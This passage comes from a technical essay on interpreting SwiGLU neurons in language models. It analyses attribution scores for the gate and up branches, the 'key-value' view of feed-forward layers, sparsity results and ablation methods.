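$$s\cdot\tfrac{k}{m}u=\tfrac{k}{m}\,a$$

If we raise the gate output and hold the up value fixed, the product at step $k$ is

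$$\tfrac{k}{m}s\cdot u=\tfrac{k}{m}\,a$$

So both procedures put the model through exactly the same states. The gradients differ, but multiplying by the value removes the difference. By the chain rule, the gradient at step $k$ is $s\,F'(\tfrac{k}{m}a)$ with respect to the up value and $u\,F'(\tfrac{k}{m}a)$ with respect to the gate output. The formula multiplies the first by $u$ and the second by $s$, and both give

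$$\frac{s\,u}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}F'\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\,a\right)$$

Varying the product directly gives the same expression again.

Neuron A has a gate output of 1.76 and an up value of 0.1. If the output has slope 1 with respect to their product, its gradient is 1.76 with respect to the up value and 0.1 with respect to the gate output. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives a score of 0.18 on both branches. Neuron C has a gate output of −0.27 and an up value of −5, and its score is 1.34 on both branches.

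The scores agree at every step, so they agree for any number of steps. Using ten steps can be inaccurate, as in the logistic example, but the error is the same for both branches. The result also holds for other targets, because the proof doesn't assume that $F$ is a probability. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026), for example, uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If the method raises a neuron's values at several token positions by the same fraction, the argument holds at each position.

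**Raising a whole layer.** Applying the formula to one neuron at a time is too slow for a large model. Llama-2-7B has 352,256 feed-forward neurons, so 16 steps and three templates would require about 17 million gradients for each question. Raising all the neurons in a layer together gives all their gradients at once, which reduces the total to 1,536 gradient computations. Dai and colleagues almost certainly did something like this, because they processed a fact with nine prompts in only 13.3 seconds. Processing one neuron at a time would have required half a million gradients per second.

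The two branches still give the same scores. The layer's input doesn't depend on the layer's own neurons, so all gate outputs stay fixed while the up values rise, and all up values stay fixed while the gate outputs rise. In both cases every product in the layer rises to the same fraction of its actual value at each step.

When all the neurons in a layer rise from zero together, a neuron's score is not its own zero-ablation effect. Suppose two neurons each have a product of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Setting either neuron to zero leaves the output at 1, so each has a zero-ablation effect of 0. When both rise together, the output reaches its maximum halfway, and each neuron gets a score of 0.5. The scores in a layer add up to the effect of removing all its neurons at once. The joint score is arguably better for finding redundant neurons, but a study should say which version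 it computed.

By this algebra, Chen and colleagues' equation can't produce different attribution scores for the up value and the gate output. Their two filters use only those scores, so they can't introduce a difference either. Rounding could move a few neurons across a threshold, but it wouldn't explain why one branch is consistently better. The reported gap is unexplained, and it isn't evidence that up values carry more knowledge than gates. The choice of branch was harmless for Saki Norouzi and colleagues, because their formula would have selected the same neurons using the gate output.

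### Calculations that do separate the branches

Other versions of the calculation can give different scores. The entries in this table follow from the chain rule.

| What the method varies | Do the up value and the gate output agree? | Does it matter whether the gate is read before or after SiLU? |
|---|---|---|
| one neuron from zero, exact integral | yes | no |
| one neuron from zero, few steps | yes | yes |
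| a whole layer from zero | yes | yes |
| several layers, each fixed at a fraction of its recorded values | no | yes |
| one neuron from a non-zero baseline, exact integral | no | no |
| the model's input, with each neuron credited for its own change | no | no |
| nothing (the gradient alone, not multiplied by the value) | no | yes |

**Before SiLU.** The likeliest way to get a difference by accident is to take the gradient at the output of gate_proj, which is the gate pre-activation $g$. This is an easy slip, since TransformerLens has a hook for $g$ but none for $s$. The derivative of SiLU is

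$$\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)=\sigma(g)\,\big(1+g\,(1-\sigma(g))\big)$$

so $g\,\mathrm{SiLU}'(g)$ equals $s$ times the factor $1+g(1-\sigma(g))$. Gradient times value therefore changes by this factor when we use $g$ in place of $s$. The factor is 1.24 at $g=2$ and 0.27 at $g=-1$. For open gates it never exceeds 1.28. For closed gates it falls to zero near $g=-1.28$ and is negative beyond that, which reverses the sign of the score.

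More steps reduce the error because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$, so the path from $g=0$ starts at a product of zero, as the other paths do. The table shows a neuron whose up value is 1 and whose output rises one for one with the product.

| $g$ | Score from $s$ or $u$ | Score from $g$, one step | Score from $g$, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.26 |
| −5 | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.04 |

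With 16 steps, the scores for $g=2$ and $g=-1$ are within about 5% of the correct values, while the score for $g=-5$ still has the wrong sign. This matters little when the up value is 1, but a large up value magnifies the error and the correct score by the same factor.

Moving a whole layer from $g=0$ to its actual values of $g$ causes a bigger problem. If a neuron's actual value is $g=-10$, its gate output falls to −0.28 along the path before settling near −0.0005, so the neuron writes several hundred times as much partway along as it does on the actual input. LAPE's thresholds suggest that most neurons have closed gates on at least half of all tokens, so thousands of neurons could do this at once. The method would then measure gradients in states that the layer never reaches on real text, however many steps it used.

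The same mistake would affect the test that follows selection. Doubling the up value or the gate output doubles their product. Doubling $g$, the gate value before SiLU, multiplies the product by 2.2 when $g$ goes from 2 to 4 and shrinks it slightly when $g$ goes from −1 to −2. A comparison that used the gate value before SiLU could therefore show a real gap in favour of the up value, caused by the shape of SiLU.

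Anyone who implements the method can quickly check for this error on one neuron and one token. The up value times its gradient should equal the gate output times its gradient, up to rounding. If the two products differ by more than that, the program is reading a different value from the one in the formula.

Integrated gradients can start from any reference value, and some studies use the neuron's value on a reference input. Let $s'$ and $u'$ be the gate output and up value on that input. Changing $u'$ to $u$ gives an exact score of $F(su)-F(su')$, while changing $s'$ to $s$ gives $F(su)-F(s'u)$. The two scores can differ greatly. Suppose a neuron's gate output is 1.76 on both inputs, but its up value rises from 0.1 to 3. The first score measures the effect of increasing the product from 0.18 to 5.28. The second is zero because the gate output didn't change.

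Here, the score for the up value measures how much the change in the up value mattered, given the current gate, and the score for the gate output measures how much its change mattered, given the current up value. Varying the product measures the effect of both changes together and is better for ranking whole neurons.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a baseline of this kind in *Truth Neurons*. They look for neurons in feed-forward and attention layers that help a model choose the true answer over a false one. Each question has two options, A and B. They compute each neuron's attribution scores for the correct and incorrect letters, and keep neurons whose score is consistently higher for the correct letter. They select neurons on one half of the dataset and run the significance tests on the other.

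In Llama-3.1-8B, setting 37 neurons to zero lowers accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, from 62.2% to 43.3%, while zeroing 37 random neurons gives 62.1%. A model that had only lost the ability to distinguish true answers from false ones should score about 50% on questions with two options. A score well below that means that the model either now tends to choose false answers or often fails to give a valid option. Only the first explanation would fit the name "truth neurons" well. In OLMo-2-7B, zeroing 655 neurons lowers accuracy from 50.8% to 49.4%, but the model was already close to the 50% expected from guessing.

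Li and colleagues' formula varies the "intermediate neuron activation output" from its baseline to its actual value. In a gated layer, that phrase could mean $s$, $u$ or $a$, and the choice matters only for some baseline inputs. Llama models have no bias terms, so an input of all zeros makes every gate, up value and product zero, and the three choices give the same scores. If the baseline is a string of filler tokens, these values are not zero, and the three choices can select different neurons. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) also defines its scores relative to a baseline input, and gives a zero vector as an example. Any study that uses a baseline other than zero should state which value it varies.

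**Varying the model's input.** Integrated gradients was originally a method for explaining outputs by inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that researchers have extended it to internal values in several incompatible ways, which need not keep the original method's guarantees. In one of them, conductance, the model's input moves gradually from a baseline to its actual value, and each internal value gets credit for its own change along the way. Since a small change in the product is

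$$da=s\,du+u\,ds$$

the scores of the up value and the gate output add up to the score of the product. If a neuron's gate output stays constant while its up value grows, the up value gets all the credit. So conductance can show how much of a neuron's effect came through each branch, which the knowledge-neuron method can't do.

In a related calculation, we raise $g$ and $u$ together from zero. If the output is linear in the product, the up value gets 44% of the credit at $g=2$ and 63% at $g=-1$. If we raise $s$ and $u$ together instead, each gets exactly half, however the output depends on the product. These percentages come from the choice of path and don't describe anything the neuron learned.

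In an earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used gradients alone to predict answers from the neurons they had selected for a subject. For each option, they added up the gradients of its probability with respect to these neurons, and chose the option with the highest total. Accuracy was 96% in biology, 67% in chemistry and 89% in geography, almost the same as when the model answered normally. Each subject had only about 20 questions, and the wrong options came from other subjects, which makes them easier to rule out.

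This calculation doesn't multiply the gradient by the neuron's value, so the proof doesn't cover it. If the gradients are with respect to the up value, as in the selection, the sign flip reverses them and changes the totals. Neither the flip nor the rescaling changes the gradient with respect to the gate output, so the gate output is the safer choice for a method that uses gradients alone.

### Does a high score mean that a neuron stores a fact?

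Dai and colleagues build on Geva and colleagues' view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories. They propose that these memories store facts, which knowledge neurons express. But a high score means only that a neuron raises the probability of the correct answer in a given prompt. Several kinds of neuron could do that for "The capital of Ireland is ___". One might promote the names of cities after the phrase "capital of", another might promote words related to Ireland, and a third might promote the word "Dublin" wherever it is plausible. Together they could produce the right answer, although none of them would contain the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

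Using several prompts doesn't rule these neurons out. The prompts differ in wording but share the answer, the country and the relation, so a neuron that responds to any of the three can pass on every prompt. Some seem to, since two facts with the same relation have an average of 1.23 neurons in common, nearly a third of a typical list, and the shared neurons can't be specific to either fact.

Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact, so the small number isn't evidence of compact storage either. Setting all of these neurons to zero still leaves the correct answer with about 71% of its original probability on average, so the answer doesn't depend on them alone.

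The method also finds neurons for things that aren't facts. Saki Norouzi and colleagues use the same formula to find neurons for word classes. Chen and colleagues find that some high-scoring neurons promote option letters, and a few of these neurons remain after filtering. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish factual neurons from grammatical ones, though the two kinds may still differ.

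The best evidence for Dai and colleagues' interpretation comes from text they did not use to select the neurons. They collected sentences from the web and measured the average activation of each fact's neurons at a blank. When the sentence contained both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and the blank replaced the answer, the average was 0.485. When the sentence contained only the first part and the blank replaced a random word, it was 0.019, and on random sentences it was −0.018. The neurons selected by the raw-activation baseline averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three kinds of sentence.

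This comparison changes two things at once, since the answer belongs in the blank only in the first group, so a neuron that promotes "Dublin" would show the same pattern. The individual examples are more informative. The neurons for Ireland's capital have an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence that calls Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but 1.27 on one that calls it the most iconic destination in Ireland. The answer is the same in both, so these neurons don't simply respond to "Dublin". They could still respond to the phrase "capital and largest city of" for any country.

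Two kinds of prompt would separate these explanations. One asks for the same answer through a different fact, such as the city where *Ulysses* takes place, and the other asks for the capital of a different country. A neuron that stores the fact about Ireland's capital should not support the answer to either prompt, while a neuron for the word "Dublin" should be active on the first and a neuron for capitals on the second. In a gated model, the same prompts could also show whether the gate or the up value responds to the fact. The attribution score can't show this because it is the same for both.

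## Should the gate be treated as the key?

Attribution scores can't separate a neuron's two branches, but the key-value account seems to require separating them. A neuron in the older layer has only one input vector to serve as its key, but a SwiGLU neuron has two. Ye and colleagues label the branch that passes through SiLU with a K, for key. They cite earlier work for the claim that the key-value account also fits SwiGLU layers, but they don't explain why this branch, rather than the other, should be the key.

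### The case for the gate

The simplest argument for treating the gate as the key is that the gate vector takes the key's place in the formula. If a neuron's up value is 1 on every token, its contribution is $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$, the same as an older neuron's with the gate vector as its key and SiLU in place of ReLU. If we instead hold the gate output at 1, the contribution becomes $(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$. This is linear in the input, with no threshold below which the neuron is inactive, so it hardly resembles a lookup.

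When both values vary, we can group the contribution like this:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)}_{\text{match with the key}}\;\;\underbrace{(w_{\text{up}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}}_{\text{value}}$$

In the older layer, the value is a fixed vector. In a SwiGLU layer, the value always lies along the same line, but its length and its direction along that line depend on the input. The layer is still a soft lookup, except that each entry returns a linear function of the input.

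The gate also has an off state. At $g=-10$, for example, the up value would have to reach about 2,200 for the product to have a magnitude of 1. The gate output stays within 0.05 of zero for every $g$ below about −4.5, whereas the up value is that close to zero only for inputs in a narrow band around $u=0$. The gate can therefore switch a neuron off for a large class of inputs, which the up vector cannot do. The sign of $g$ also has a fixed meaning, unlike the sign of $u$.

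On this view, the gate determines when the neuron acts, and the up value determines how much it writes and in which direction. Yin and Li (2026) come closest to defending this view in *SGA-Sparse*. They train language models to use only a small share of their feed-forward neurons on each token, and they use the gate to select those neurons. They suggest that SiLU suits this job because it is smooth and bounded below. If the up branch were used for selection instead, it would have to both rank the neurons and carry unbounded values.

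Yin and Li use the same idea to justify storing the gate matrix with 2 bits per weight and the up and output matrices with 4. They argue that the gate has to preserve only the order of the neurons, while the other two have to preserve exact values. This is a hypothesis, and they leave other allocations of bits to future work. The choice also has a practical reason: the gate matrix is the only one of the three that their method reads in full for every token.

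### The up vector also matches a pattern

One objection is that the up vector also reads the input, so a neuron's response to a pattern depends on both vectors. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in OLMo-7B whose gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal but seem to detect the same concept, and they call this double checking. For example, both reading vectors of neuron 28.9766 respond when the model is already predicting "well", and the neuron then promotes that word. Its largest activation in their sample is on "Oh", in a text that continues with "well". The two vectors of neuron 29.10900 together detect when the model is predicting words such as "today" or "nowadays" but not "these". The neuron then promotes "these", as in "these days".

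Gerstner and Schütze use a two-dimensional example to explain how this is possible. Let the gate vector be $(1,0)$, the up vector $(0,1)$ and the concept's direction $(1,1)$. The gate and up vectors are orthogonal, but each has a cosine of about 0.7 with the concept. If both vectors were $(1,0)$, the neuron would activate whenever the first coordinate was positive, which is half of the plane. With the original vectors, it activates positively only when both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. The second vector makes the detector more precise.

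This account treats SiLU as ReLU and covers only positive activations. The table shows what the same neuron does in all four quadrants of the plane.

| Input | Match with the concept | $s$ | $u$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 2.86 | 3 | 8.57 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | 2.86 | −3 | −8.57 |
| (−3, 3) | 0 | −0.14 | 3 | −0.43 |
| (−3, −3) | −6 | −0.14 | −3 | 0.43 |

On the second input, the concept is absent but the gate is wide open, and the neuron's output is as large as on the first input but has the opposite sign. So the neuron still responds strongly when the up vector's check fails. This partly supports the case for the gate, because both strong responses occur where the gate is open. But a study that measured only the gate would count the first two inputs as equally good matches for the concept.

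It remains unclear how common double checking is. The direct evidence comes from a few late-layer neurons that Gerstner and Schütze expected to be interpretable. They also found that gate and up vectors are mostly near-orthogonal in all 12 models they examined, and they suggest that the usefulness of double checking may explain this. But two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, so near-orthogonality needs no special explanation. To find more cases, researchers would have to show that both vectors of a neuron have unusually high cosines with the same token or concept.

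Gerstner and Schütze also sorted neurons by whether their output vector resembles one of their reading vectors, meaning that the cosine between the two is at least 0.5 in absolute value. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons meet this criterion, and up to 50% do in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these neurons are of a type the researchers call conditional enrichment. Their output vector points roughly the same way as their up vector, while their gate vector is roughly orthogonal to both.

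Suppose that the up and output vectors of such a neuron represent the word "review", and that its gate vector represents the prediction of a verb. When the model predicts a verb, the neuron pushes the residual stream further towards "review" if it already points that way, and further away if it points away. The gate therefore sets the condition under which the neuron acts on the concept that the up vector represents.

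This arrangement fits the grouped formula well. The key represents "a verb comes next", and the value amplifies one direction. But researchers looking for concept neurons probably want to find "review", which the gate doesn't represent in this neuron. Selecting texts by the gate output would find contexts that call for a verb, while selecting them by the product would narrow these to contexts in which "review" is also likely or unlikely.

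The roles can also be reversed. In what Gerstner and Schütze call a proportional change neuron, the output vector resembles the gate vector, and the up vector is orthogonal to both. If the gate vector now represents "review" and the up vector represents the prediction of a verb, the neuron promotes "review" when the model predicts a verb and suppresses it otherwise. Proportional change neurons make up a larger share of the relatively few neurons in late layers that write in a direction they read. The gate can therefore hold either the concept or only the condition, so we can't infer its role from its name.

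### A gate just below zero can still write

The invented neuron C had the largest product of its three, although its gate was slightly negative. Treating the gate as a key can also hide such cases, because it suggests that a closed gate means no match. Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope tool helps find them in real models, because it sorts a neuron's activations by the signs of its gate and up value.

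The underlying dataset covers every feed-forward neuron in OLMo-7B, on 45,734 texts totaling about 20 million tokens. Gerstner and Schütze recorded how often each of the four sign combinations occurs. They also recorded the average and the most extreme values of $g$, $s$, $u$ and $a$, and the positions where the extremes occur. The website shows 16 texts for each of these values for a few selected neurons.

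Neuron 31.9634 is in the last layer of OLMo-7B. In GLUScope, its output vector points towards the unembedding of "again" and a few similar tokens, while its gate and up vectors both point away from "again". The table describes the neuron's behaviour for each combination of gate and up signs. The sign of the product of the gate and up activations determines the effect on "again".

| Gate | Up | Share of tokens | Most extreme product | Effect on "again" | Typical contexts |
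|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | under 15% | 3.48 | promotes it | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | 67.7% | −5.12 | suppresses it | next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| negative | positive | under 15% | not stated | suppresses it | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | 17.34% | 1.58 | promotes it | "again" is the next token or a plausible one |

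(The two combinations with a positive up value together account for the remaining 15% of tokens.)

The last row contains the contexts that a researcher would hope to find for an "again" neuron. A typical example is the token "once", which "again" often follows. In these contexts, the residual stream already points weakly towards "again". The gate vector points the other way, so $g$ and the gate output are both slightly negative. The up value is negative for the same reason, so its product with the gate output is positive. The neuron then strengthens the existing prediction of "again".

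Most of the product's magnitude here comes from the up value. Since the gate output can't fall below −0.28, a product of 1.58 requires an up value of at least 5.7 in magnitude. It also requires $g$ to stay in a fairly narrow range. If "again" were so strongly present that $g$ fell to −5, the gate output would shrink to −0.03, and the same up value would give a product of only about 0.2.

A search based on open gates would miss these contexts. A search for the largest products would miss them too, because the largest positive products, up to 3.48, occur on tokens with no apparent connection to "again". The strongest is on "door" before "often", and the next is on the last part of "volcanoes" before "body". Collecting the most positive and most negative products separately, as Choi and colleagues do, would not reveal the pattern either, because both sets would consist of texts where the gate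 is open.

The most frequent combination also makes sense given the output vector. When the next token is likely to be "meanwhile" or "instead", the neuron makes "again" less likely. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this keeps the model from predicting "again", which has a similar meaning. They are more tentative about the open-gate contexts where the neuron promotes "again" for no obvious reason. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the residual stream sometimes points away from "again" by accident, and the neuron may correct this.

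Gerstner and Schütze's 2025 paper gives this neuron the opposite signs, as described in the section on signs. In that paper, the output vector points away from "again" and the products in the "again" contexts are negative, so the neuron still promotes "again". The gate is slightly negative in both versions.

In the GLUScope version, the gate and up values have the same sign on at most 32% of tokens, much less often than the weights alone would suggest. The gate and up vectors have a cosine of 0.72, so if inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the signs would match on about 75% of tokens. Real inputs to a layer share a common direction, which can make one value mostly positive and the other mostly negative even when the two vectors are similar.

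An open gate need not indicate a match with anything in particular. The gate of neuron 31.9634, for example, is open on at least two thirds of tokens, so its closed state is rarer and more informative. Other neurons may be similar. Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between the cosine of a neuron's up and output vectors and the share of tokens on which its gate is open. Gates therefore tend to be open more often in neurons that counteract what their up vector reads than in neurons that reinforce it.

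This evidence against treating the gate as the key comes from one neuron, and the products involved are small. The largest product in the "again" contexts is less than a third as large as the neuron's most extreme product. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that negative values of the function can play a crucial role in how transformers work, but the evidence from this neuron doesn't yet show that the role is crucial. They didn't test how much the probability of "again" falls when the neuron's negative gate outputs are set to zero.

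Some evidence suggests that negative values matter more widely. The neurons that Kong and colleagues studied separate similar inputs by differences in their negative pre-activations. A rule that treats every negative gate as a failed match discards these differences, even though, for the same up value, a neuron's output is about eight times as large at $g=-1$ as at $g=-5$.

The GLUScope dataset could settle how much closed gates contribute overall. Within one sign combination, the product never changes sign, so the absolute value of its average is also its average size. Let $f_j$ be the frequency of combination $j$ and $\bar a_j$ the neuron's average product in it. The share of the neuron's total output that it writes while its gate is closed is

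$$\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{closed}} f_j\,|\bar a_j|}{\sum_{j} f_j\,|\bar a_j|}$$

The numerator covers the two combinations with a negative gate, and the denominator covers all four. If this share were close to zero for nearly all neurons, treating a closed gate as "off" would be a good approximation. A sign flip or a rescaling of the weights does not change the share.

### A different "key" in knowledge editing

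In knowledge-editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT, "key" means something else. These methods change individual facts in a model by modifying the output matrix of one or more feed-forward layers. They treat this matrix alone as the memory. The key is the whole vector that enters the matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out. In a SwiGLU layer, this key is the list of all the neurons' products, so it depends on both the gate and up values.

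A simple version of such an edit shows why the up values matter. Let $W$ be the output matrix, $k$ the vector of products on a prompt about some fact, and $v^*$ the output that would produce the new answer. The smallest change to $W$ that gives this output is

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

On another prompt, with products $k'$, the edit changes the layer's output by $(v^*-Wk)$ times $(k\cdot k')/(k\cdot k)$, so the change is proportional to the dot product of $k$ and $k'$.

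Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both gate outputs are 1 on each of two prompts. If the up values are 1 and 1 on the first prompt and 1 and −1 on the second, the vectors of gate-up products are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Their dot product is zero, so an edit for the first prompt leaves the second unchanged. Treating the gate outputs as the key would give both prompts the same key.

With this kind of key, a sign flip reverses the same entry in both vectors, so their overlap doesn't change. Rescaling changes the overlap by giving some neurons more weight than others. The edit can avoid this dependence on scale by first using the products' covariance matrix to correct for their typical sizes and correlations.

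The two uses of "key" are compatible. In Geva and colleagues' account, each neuron has its own key, a set of weights that stays the same on every input. In knowledge editing, the key is the set of activations across the whole layer for a given input. The gate vector can be called the key only in the first sense, so a result about keys from the editing literature isn't evidence about the gate in particular.

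### How well does the gate predict the product?

Even if the gate isn't the whole key, it might be a good enough guide to which neurons write the most. Research on faster models tests this by computing one branch for all neurons, keeping the neurons with the largest absolute values in that branch, and computing the other branch only for those. The products of the kept neurons are exact, so any loss of performance comes from dropping the wrong neurons.

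*Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) compared two such methods, CATS and COUNTDOWN, on ten models. CATS selects by the gate output, and COUNTDOWN selects by the up value. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks, including tests of grade-school mathematics and general knowledge, for all ten models together and for Llama 3 8B alone.

| Neurons skipped | Ten models, by gate | Ten models, by up value | Llama 3 8B, by gate | Llama 3 8B, by up value |
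|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| 60% | 59.2 | 68.6 | 65.9 | 68.7 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 64.8 | 44.1 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 30.7 | 50.1 | 26.7 | 44.2 |

Selecting neurons by the up value works better than selecting them by the gate in every model at every level, 30 comparisons in all. When the gate is used to skip 90% of neurons, Llama 3 8B scores close to what guessing would give, about 25. Part of the problem is that either branch alone is an incomplete guide. When Liu and colleagues selected neurons by the exact product, they could skip 70% of them with less than a 3% increase in perplexity in most models. But both branches are incomplete, so this doesn't explain why the gate does worse.

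Szatkowski and colleagues found a much smaller difference between the branches in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They measured the largest share of values they could set to zero while keeping at least 99% of the model's accuracy. This share was highest for the product. It was similar for the gate output and the up value, though it may be higher for the gate output in the largest models.

The two results can be reconciled, because Szatkowski and colleagues stop at a loss of 1%, before most of the damage in the table above occurs. Yin and Li compared the branches at several sparsity levels and found the up value clearly better only when at least half of the neurons were skipped. So the branches are about equally good at identifying neurons that hardly matter, but the up value is better at identifying the small group that matters most.

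Szatkowski and colleagues' result also weakens the argument from the off state. At most model sizes, the gate output doesn't tolerate many more zeros than the up value. It should if SiLU pushes many gate outputs close to zero, as methods that select by the gate assume, because the up value passes through no such function. Neurons do have an off state, but they don't seem to be in it often enough to give the gate a clear advantage.

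Yin and Li explain the gate's poor results by pointing out that a neuron with a small gate output can still matter if its up value is large. This is true, but a neuron with a small up value can also matter if its gate output is large, so some other difference between the two branches must explain why the up value predicts better.

The shape of SiLU is one possible explanation. Between $g=-2.5$ and $g=-0.5$, the gate output stays between about −0.19 and −0.28. If many of a layer's gates are in this range, their outputs are almost the same size, and which of these neurons write the most depends on the up values. The up value has no such flat region.

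Another possibility is that selection by the gate ignores constant differences between neurons. Suppose one neuron's up value is usually around 5 and another's around 0.1. If their gate outputs are equal, the first neuron's product is typically 50 times as large, but the gate outputs don't reflect this. Multiplying each gate output by the neuron's average absolute up value and by the length of its output vector would correct for such differences with very little extra compute. The up value could be corrected in the same way. Comparing the two after these corrections would show how much of the gap comes from the values themselves and how much from these constants.

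Both explanations concern how different neurons rank on the same token. Studies of language or concept neurons usually compare one neuron across different tokens instead. A neuron's gate output could closely track the size of its product across tokens, even if gate outputs are a poor way to compare it with other neurons. The efficiency studies don't test whether this happens.

A simple calculation would. Since $\log|a|=\log|s|+\log|u|$, the variance of $\log|a|$ over tokens splits into two parts:

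$$\mathrm{Var}(\log|a|)=\mathrm{Cov}(\log|s|,\log|a|)+\mathrm{Cov}(\log|u|,\log|a|)$$

Dividing both parts by the total gives the share of the variation that comes from each branch. If the gate's share is 0.9 for a neuron, the gate nearly determines how much the neuron writes. Rescaling the up vector adds a constant to the logarithms, so it doesn't change the shares. Values near zero have large negative logarithms that can dominate the variation, so the calculation should leave out tokens on which the neuron writes almost nothing.

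**Training can reverse the gate's disadvantage.** Yin and Li first compared selecting neurons by the gate with selecting them by the up value in the original Llama-3.2-3B. Selection by the gate scored 12.9 points lower with 75% of neurons skipped and 9.8 points lower with 85% skipped. (The gap is probably smaller at 85% because selection by the gate has already brought the score close to guessing.) They then continued to train the whole model using only the selected neurons, once selecting by the gate and once by the up value.

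With 75% skipped, the difference disappeared. With 85% skipped, the gate overtook the up value after about 2.5 billion tokens and was 1.5 points ahead after 10 billion, on average over four runs. The gate was also ahead in Qwen-3.5-4B after 10 billion tokens of this training, by 0.9 points with 75% skipped and 1.3 points with 85% skipped.

This is the best evidence that the gate is well suited to determining when a neuron acts, but it doesn't show that the gate already has this role in ordinary models. The extra training penalises the model whenever the gate drops a necessary neuron, so the model learns to concentrate its important products where the gate outputs are large. Standard training has no such penalty, and in standard models the gate remains the weaker guide to which neurons matter. Researchers interpreting Llama or Qwen therefore can't assume that the gate has a role it only takes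 on after further training.

### Three questions behind the word "key"

Three questions that had a shared answer in a ReLU layer need separate answers in SwiGLU.

| Question | Older ReLU layer | SwiGLU layer |
|---|---|---|
| When does the neuron fire? | when its coefficient is above zero | roughly when its gate is open, though a gate just below zero can still write |
| What pattern does it match? | the direction of its key | a combination of its gate and up vectors, which can differ between sign combinations |
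| How strongly does it write, and in which direction? | its coefficient times its output vector | its product times its output vector |

Treating the gate as the key is reasonable only for the first question. A study of when neurons switch on can use the gate and state the threshold. For the second question, a researcher should examine texts from all four sign combinations, because neuron 31.9634 does something recognisable in two of them, and the gate is open in only one of those two. Answering the third question requires the product.

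The word "key" tends to obscure what a study has shown. It is more precise to say that a neuron's gate opens mostly on French text than that the neuron has a French key, because the first statement leaves open whether the up vector also responds to French and whether the neuron writes anything that affects French output.

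## Testing a selection by intervention

A neuron whose gate opens mostly on French text may still have no effect on the model's French. To test for an effect, researchers change the neuron's activation and measure how the output changes. Most set the activation to zero, which gives the same result whichever definition of activation they use.

### Zero-ablation is the same for every reading

A neuron adds $s\,u\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. Setting $s$, $u$ or $a$ to zero makes this product zero, and so does setting $g$ to zero, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(0)=0$. Four programs that each set a different one of these values to zero will therefore produce identical outputs, apart from rounding.

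Ablating LAPE neurons therefore shows that they matter for particular languages, but not that the gate was the right number to intervene on.

Zero-ablation can still compare two lists of neurons. We could select 1% of neurons by gate output and 1% by contribution size, then zero each list in turn. If zeroing one list damaged French more and other languages less, the reading used to select that list would be better at finding neurons for French.

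Zero is not always a neutral value, though. If a neuron's product is close to −2 on nearly all text, the neuron adds almost the same vector everywhere, and later layers have adapted to it during training. Zeroing the neuron removes this constant and can harm the model's performance in every language. Replacing the product with its average over a mixed corpus keeps the constant and removes only the variation, which researchers usually want to test. The choice of reading matters again when the replacement value is not zero.

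### Other interventions depend on the reading

In this example, a neuron has $g=1$, and so $s=0.73$, on two tokens. Its up value is −4 on the first and +1 on the second. The table shows the number that multiplies its output vector after each intervention.

| Intervention | Token with $u=-4$ | Token with $u=+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.92 | 0.73 |
| set $g$, $s$, $u$ or $a$ to zero | 0 | 0 |
| hold $s$ at 2 | −8 | 2 |
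| hold $a$ at 2 | 2 | 2 |
| add 2 to $s$ | −10.92 | 2.73 |
| add 2 to $a$ | −0.92 | 2.73 |
| double $s$, $u$ or $a$ | −5.85 | 1.46 |
| double $g$ | −7.05 | 1.76 |

If the gate output is held at 2, the neuron writes $2u\,w_{\text{out}}$, which pushes in opposite directions on the two tokens because $u$ has opposite signs on them. If the product is held at 2, the neuron writes $2\,w_{\text{out}}$ on both. The first intervention tests what the neuron would do if its gate were always open, and the second tests what its output vector does to the model. Both are sensible tests, but a paper that mentions only "setting the activation to 2" could be describing either one.

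Holding the product at a chosen number also brings back the problem of the arbitrary sign, because after the sign flip a product of +2 writes the opposite vector. Taking the value from real text, such as the neuron's average product on French, solves this because that average changes sign along with the weights.

**Replacing a value with its mean.** If we fix the gate output at its mean $\bar s$, the neuron's average product over the same text becomes $\bar s\,\bar u$. If we fix the product at its own mean, the average is

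$$\bar a=\bar s\,\bar u+\mathrm{Cov}(s,u)$$

The average of $su$ and the product of the averages differ by the covariance of $s$ and $u$, which can be large enough to give them opposite signs. Suppose that a neuron has $s=2$ and $u=1$ on half of all French tokens, and $s$ almost 0 and $u=-3$ on the other half. Its average product is +1. The means of $s$ and $u$ are 1 and −1, so fixing the gate output at its mean gives an average product of −1. An intervention meant to imitate the neuron's normal behaviour on French would therefore push in the opposite direction on average.

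Multiplying any one of $s$, $u$ or $a$ by a given factor always has the same effect, even after the sign flip or the rescaling of the weights. The effect of doubling $g$ depends on its starting value. Doubling $g$ multiplies the product by 2.41 in the table, but would divide it by about 74 at $g=-5$.

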